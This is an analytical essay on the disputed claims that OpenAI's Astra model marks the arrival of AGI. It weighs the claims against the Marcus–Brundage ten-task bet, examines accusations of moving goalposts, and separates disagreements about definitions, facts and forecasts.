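When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Live Science quotes him as saying that in a couple of years people might look back and date AGI to "about this model". R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that earlier in the year he had put himself at 70 to 80% of the way there.

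Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, was less cautious. "AGI has arrived," he wrote on 6 September. Diario TI reports that he also said the model was trained on more than 100,000 Nvidia units and that another 400,000 Nvidia processors were on the way. He had already declared AGI achieved in March (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI’*). His standard then was an AI agent that creates an app briefly worth a billion dollars, and he put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* adds that he had dismissed the term as effectively meaningless shortly before the September post.

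Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". That was true of Huang's post. But in his first comments on Astra, reproduced in gleem's forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus had called it impressive and apparently a genuine advance, and said the key question was how robust its abilities were. He also felt vindicated, because Astra built explicit symbolic models of the games it played, an approach he had promoted for nearly a decade.

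Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was very confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right. But one such failure wouldn't show that Astra lacks general intelligence, since clever adults also fail at things that some children find easy. Many such failures would be stronger evidence.

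Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected that the claims about Astra don't fit OpenAI's own charter, which defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. GDPval-AA is one test of such work, covering 44 occupations. Live Science reports that Astra ranked significantly lower on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so by that measure Astra is no closer to AGI than Sol.

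Huang has an interest in the claim because Nvidia sells the processors. OpenAI's investors valued it at $852 billion in March, and NDTV's *Every Tech Bro Loves His Movable AGI Goalpost* argues that the promise of AGI helps justify such valuations. Marcus sold an AI company to Uber and writes books critical of the industry, and his reputation depends partly on the limits of language models. The consultancy Forrester also declared that AGI had arrived, and used the announcement to advertise a report and guidance sessions. Chen and colleagues are academics with no obvious product to sell. These interests don't make the claims false, but they are a good reason to ignore declarations that come without a test.

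### The ten tasks

Marcus's own standard comes from a December 2024 bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They chose ten tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. If AI can do eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. Someone who cared only about the money would need to be about 91% sure of success to take Brundage's side.

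| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film; answer questions about a new novel; write short biographies without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within hours and solve puzzles in it |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most capable people | Write Pulitzer-quality books; write Oscar-quality screenplays; make Nobel-quality discoveries; translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

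(The bet gives the number of tasks at each level without naming them, so the table follows the order of its list.)

A panel of judges will decide. Ten separate systems would not count, but developers may adapt a system to each task with roughly a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. The list leaves out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly because Marcus and Brundage did not want the result to depend on advances in hardware.

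Passing would be impressive, but failing would prove very little, because an ordinary adult who managed all four tasks in the top row would still score only four out of ten, and almost nobody could do eight. Diario TI reports Marcus's estimate that Astra might manage one or two. The specific tasks Astra failed would tell us more about general intelligence than that number, since failures in the top row would be much stronger evidence against it than failing the Nobel Prize task. The video-game task is the closest to ARC-AGI-3, but ARC-AGI-3's small, turn-based grid games cover much less than "almost any new video game".

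### Who moved the goalposts?

In *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, Forrester accuses independent critics of moving the goalposts towards superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond any human's, and points to Marcus's list. The charge is partly right. Marcus (2022) offered Elon Musk a bet in which AGI required only three of five tasks: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in any kitchen, writing bug-free code and translating proofs. Four of the five reappear in the 2024 list, so a system that did only those four would have passed in 2022 but would fail now. The change doesn't affect Marcus's verdict on Astra, though, because one or two tasks would not have been enough in 2022 either.

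Supporters of AGI claims can also change the standard, by lowering it. Forrester defines AGI as software that pursues goals across domains, but the "competent" stage that it says Astra has reached requires only effective work within a specific domain, under close supervision. It also finds that Astra barely meets two of its three criteria.

Chen and colleagues object more generally to any theory that always predicts machines will fail just beyond what they have already done, calling it "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism". Repeated success at tests once thought out of reach should count for something, and an invented example gives an idea of how much.

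Suppose someone is 80% sure that only a generally intelligent system could pass a certain test, and thinks there is a 10% chance that a particular model is generally intelligent. If it is, it will pass with probability 0.9. If it isn't, it can pass only if the test has a narrow solution after all, and then half the time. The overall chance of a pass is

(0.1 × 0.9) + (0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.18

If the model passes, the probability that it is generally intelligent rises to 0.09 / 0.18, or 50%, and the person's confidence in the test falls from 80% to 40%. So it is reasonable to trust a test less after a machine passes it, as long as one also becomes more confident that the machine is generally intelligent. If the model then passes a second, unrelated test that the person trusts at only 40%, the probability of general intelligence rises from 50% to 75%.

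The best reply to the charge of moving the goalposts is that tests lose their value once developers build systems to pass them. An optician who learned that a patient had memorised the eye chart would be right to change the letters. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe a similar problem in medicine, where models stayed accurate when key information was missing but became unstable after small changes to the questions. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford University, suspect that AI companies also rerun tests with slightly different prompts or software to find the highest score. After Astra's launch, OpenAI changed its published hallucination rate, a measure of how often the model makes things up, from 4.2% to 2.0% and then back.

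A fair replacement test should measure the same ability as the old one, be about as hard for people, and have its pass mark fixed before anyone sees the results. Changing the letters on an eye chart meets these conditions, but asking the patient to read it from across the street doesn't, because that makes the test harder.

### Definitions, facts and forecasts

Much of the argument about Astra mixes up three kinds of disagreement, which need different kinds of answer.

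| Question | Kind | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Does general intelligence require skill with physical objects? | Definition | Agreeing on how to use the term |
| Must a system learn as efficiently as a person? | Definition | Agreeing on how to use the term |
| How much did Astra practise on games like ARC-AGI-3? | Fact | OpenAI's training records |
| Do Astra's test scores carry over to unfamiliar jobs? | Fact | Trials in those jobs |
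| Will AI do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027? | Forecast | The judges' decision |
| Will current methods stall before they match people? | Forecast | Waiting, though early signs may help |

Astra did very well at the ARC-AGI-3 games and at hard mathematics, but it never managed to insert a plug. Two people who accept every published result about Astra can still disagree about whether it has general intelligence. Someone who uses the Nature definition and doesn't count motor skills would say that it does, while someone who uses ARC Prize's definition, which does count them, would say that it doesn't.

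Suppose Ann and Bill both say there is a 60% chance that Astra could learn to keep an unfamiliar charity's accounts within a month. If they also agree about every other task, they disagree only about what a word means, and no further experiment would help. If Ann says 80% and Bill says 30%, they disagree about what Astra can do, and testing it on a few charities with untidy accounts could show who is closer to the truth. They might also agree about Astra but disagree about whether its successors will be able to insert a plug by 2028. Knowing everything Astra can do today might not settle that disagreement, because it is about a forecast.
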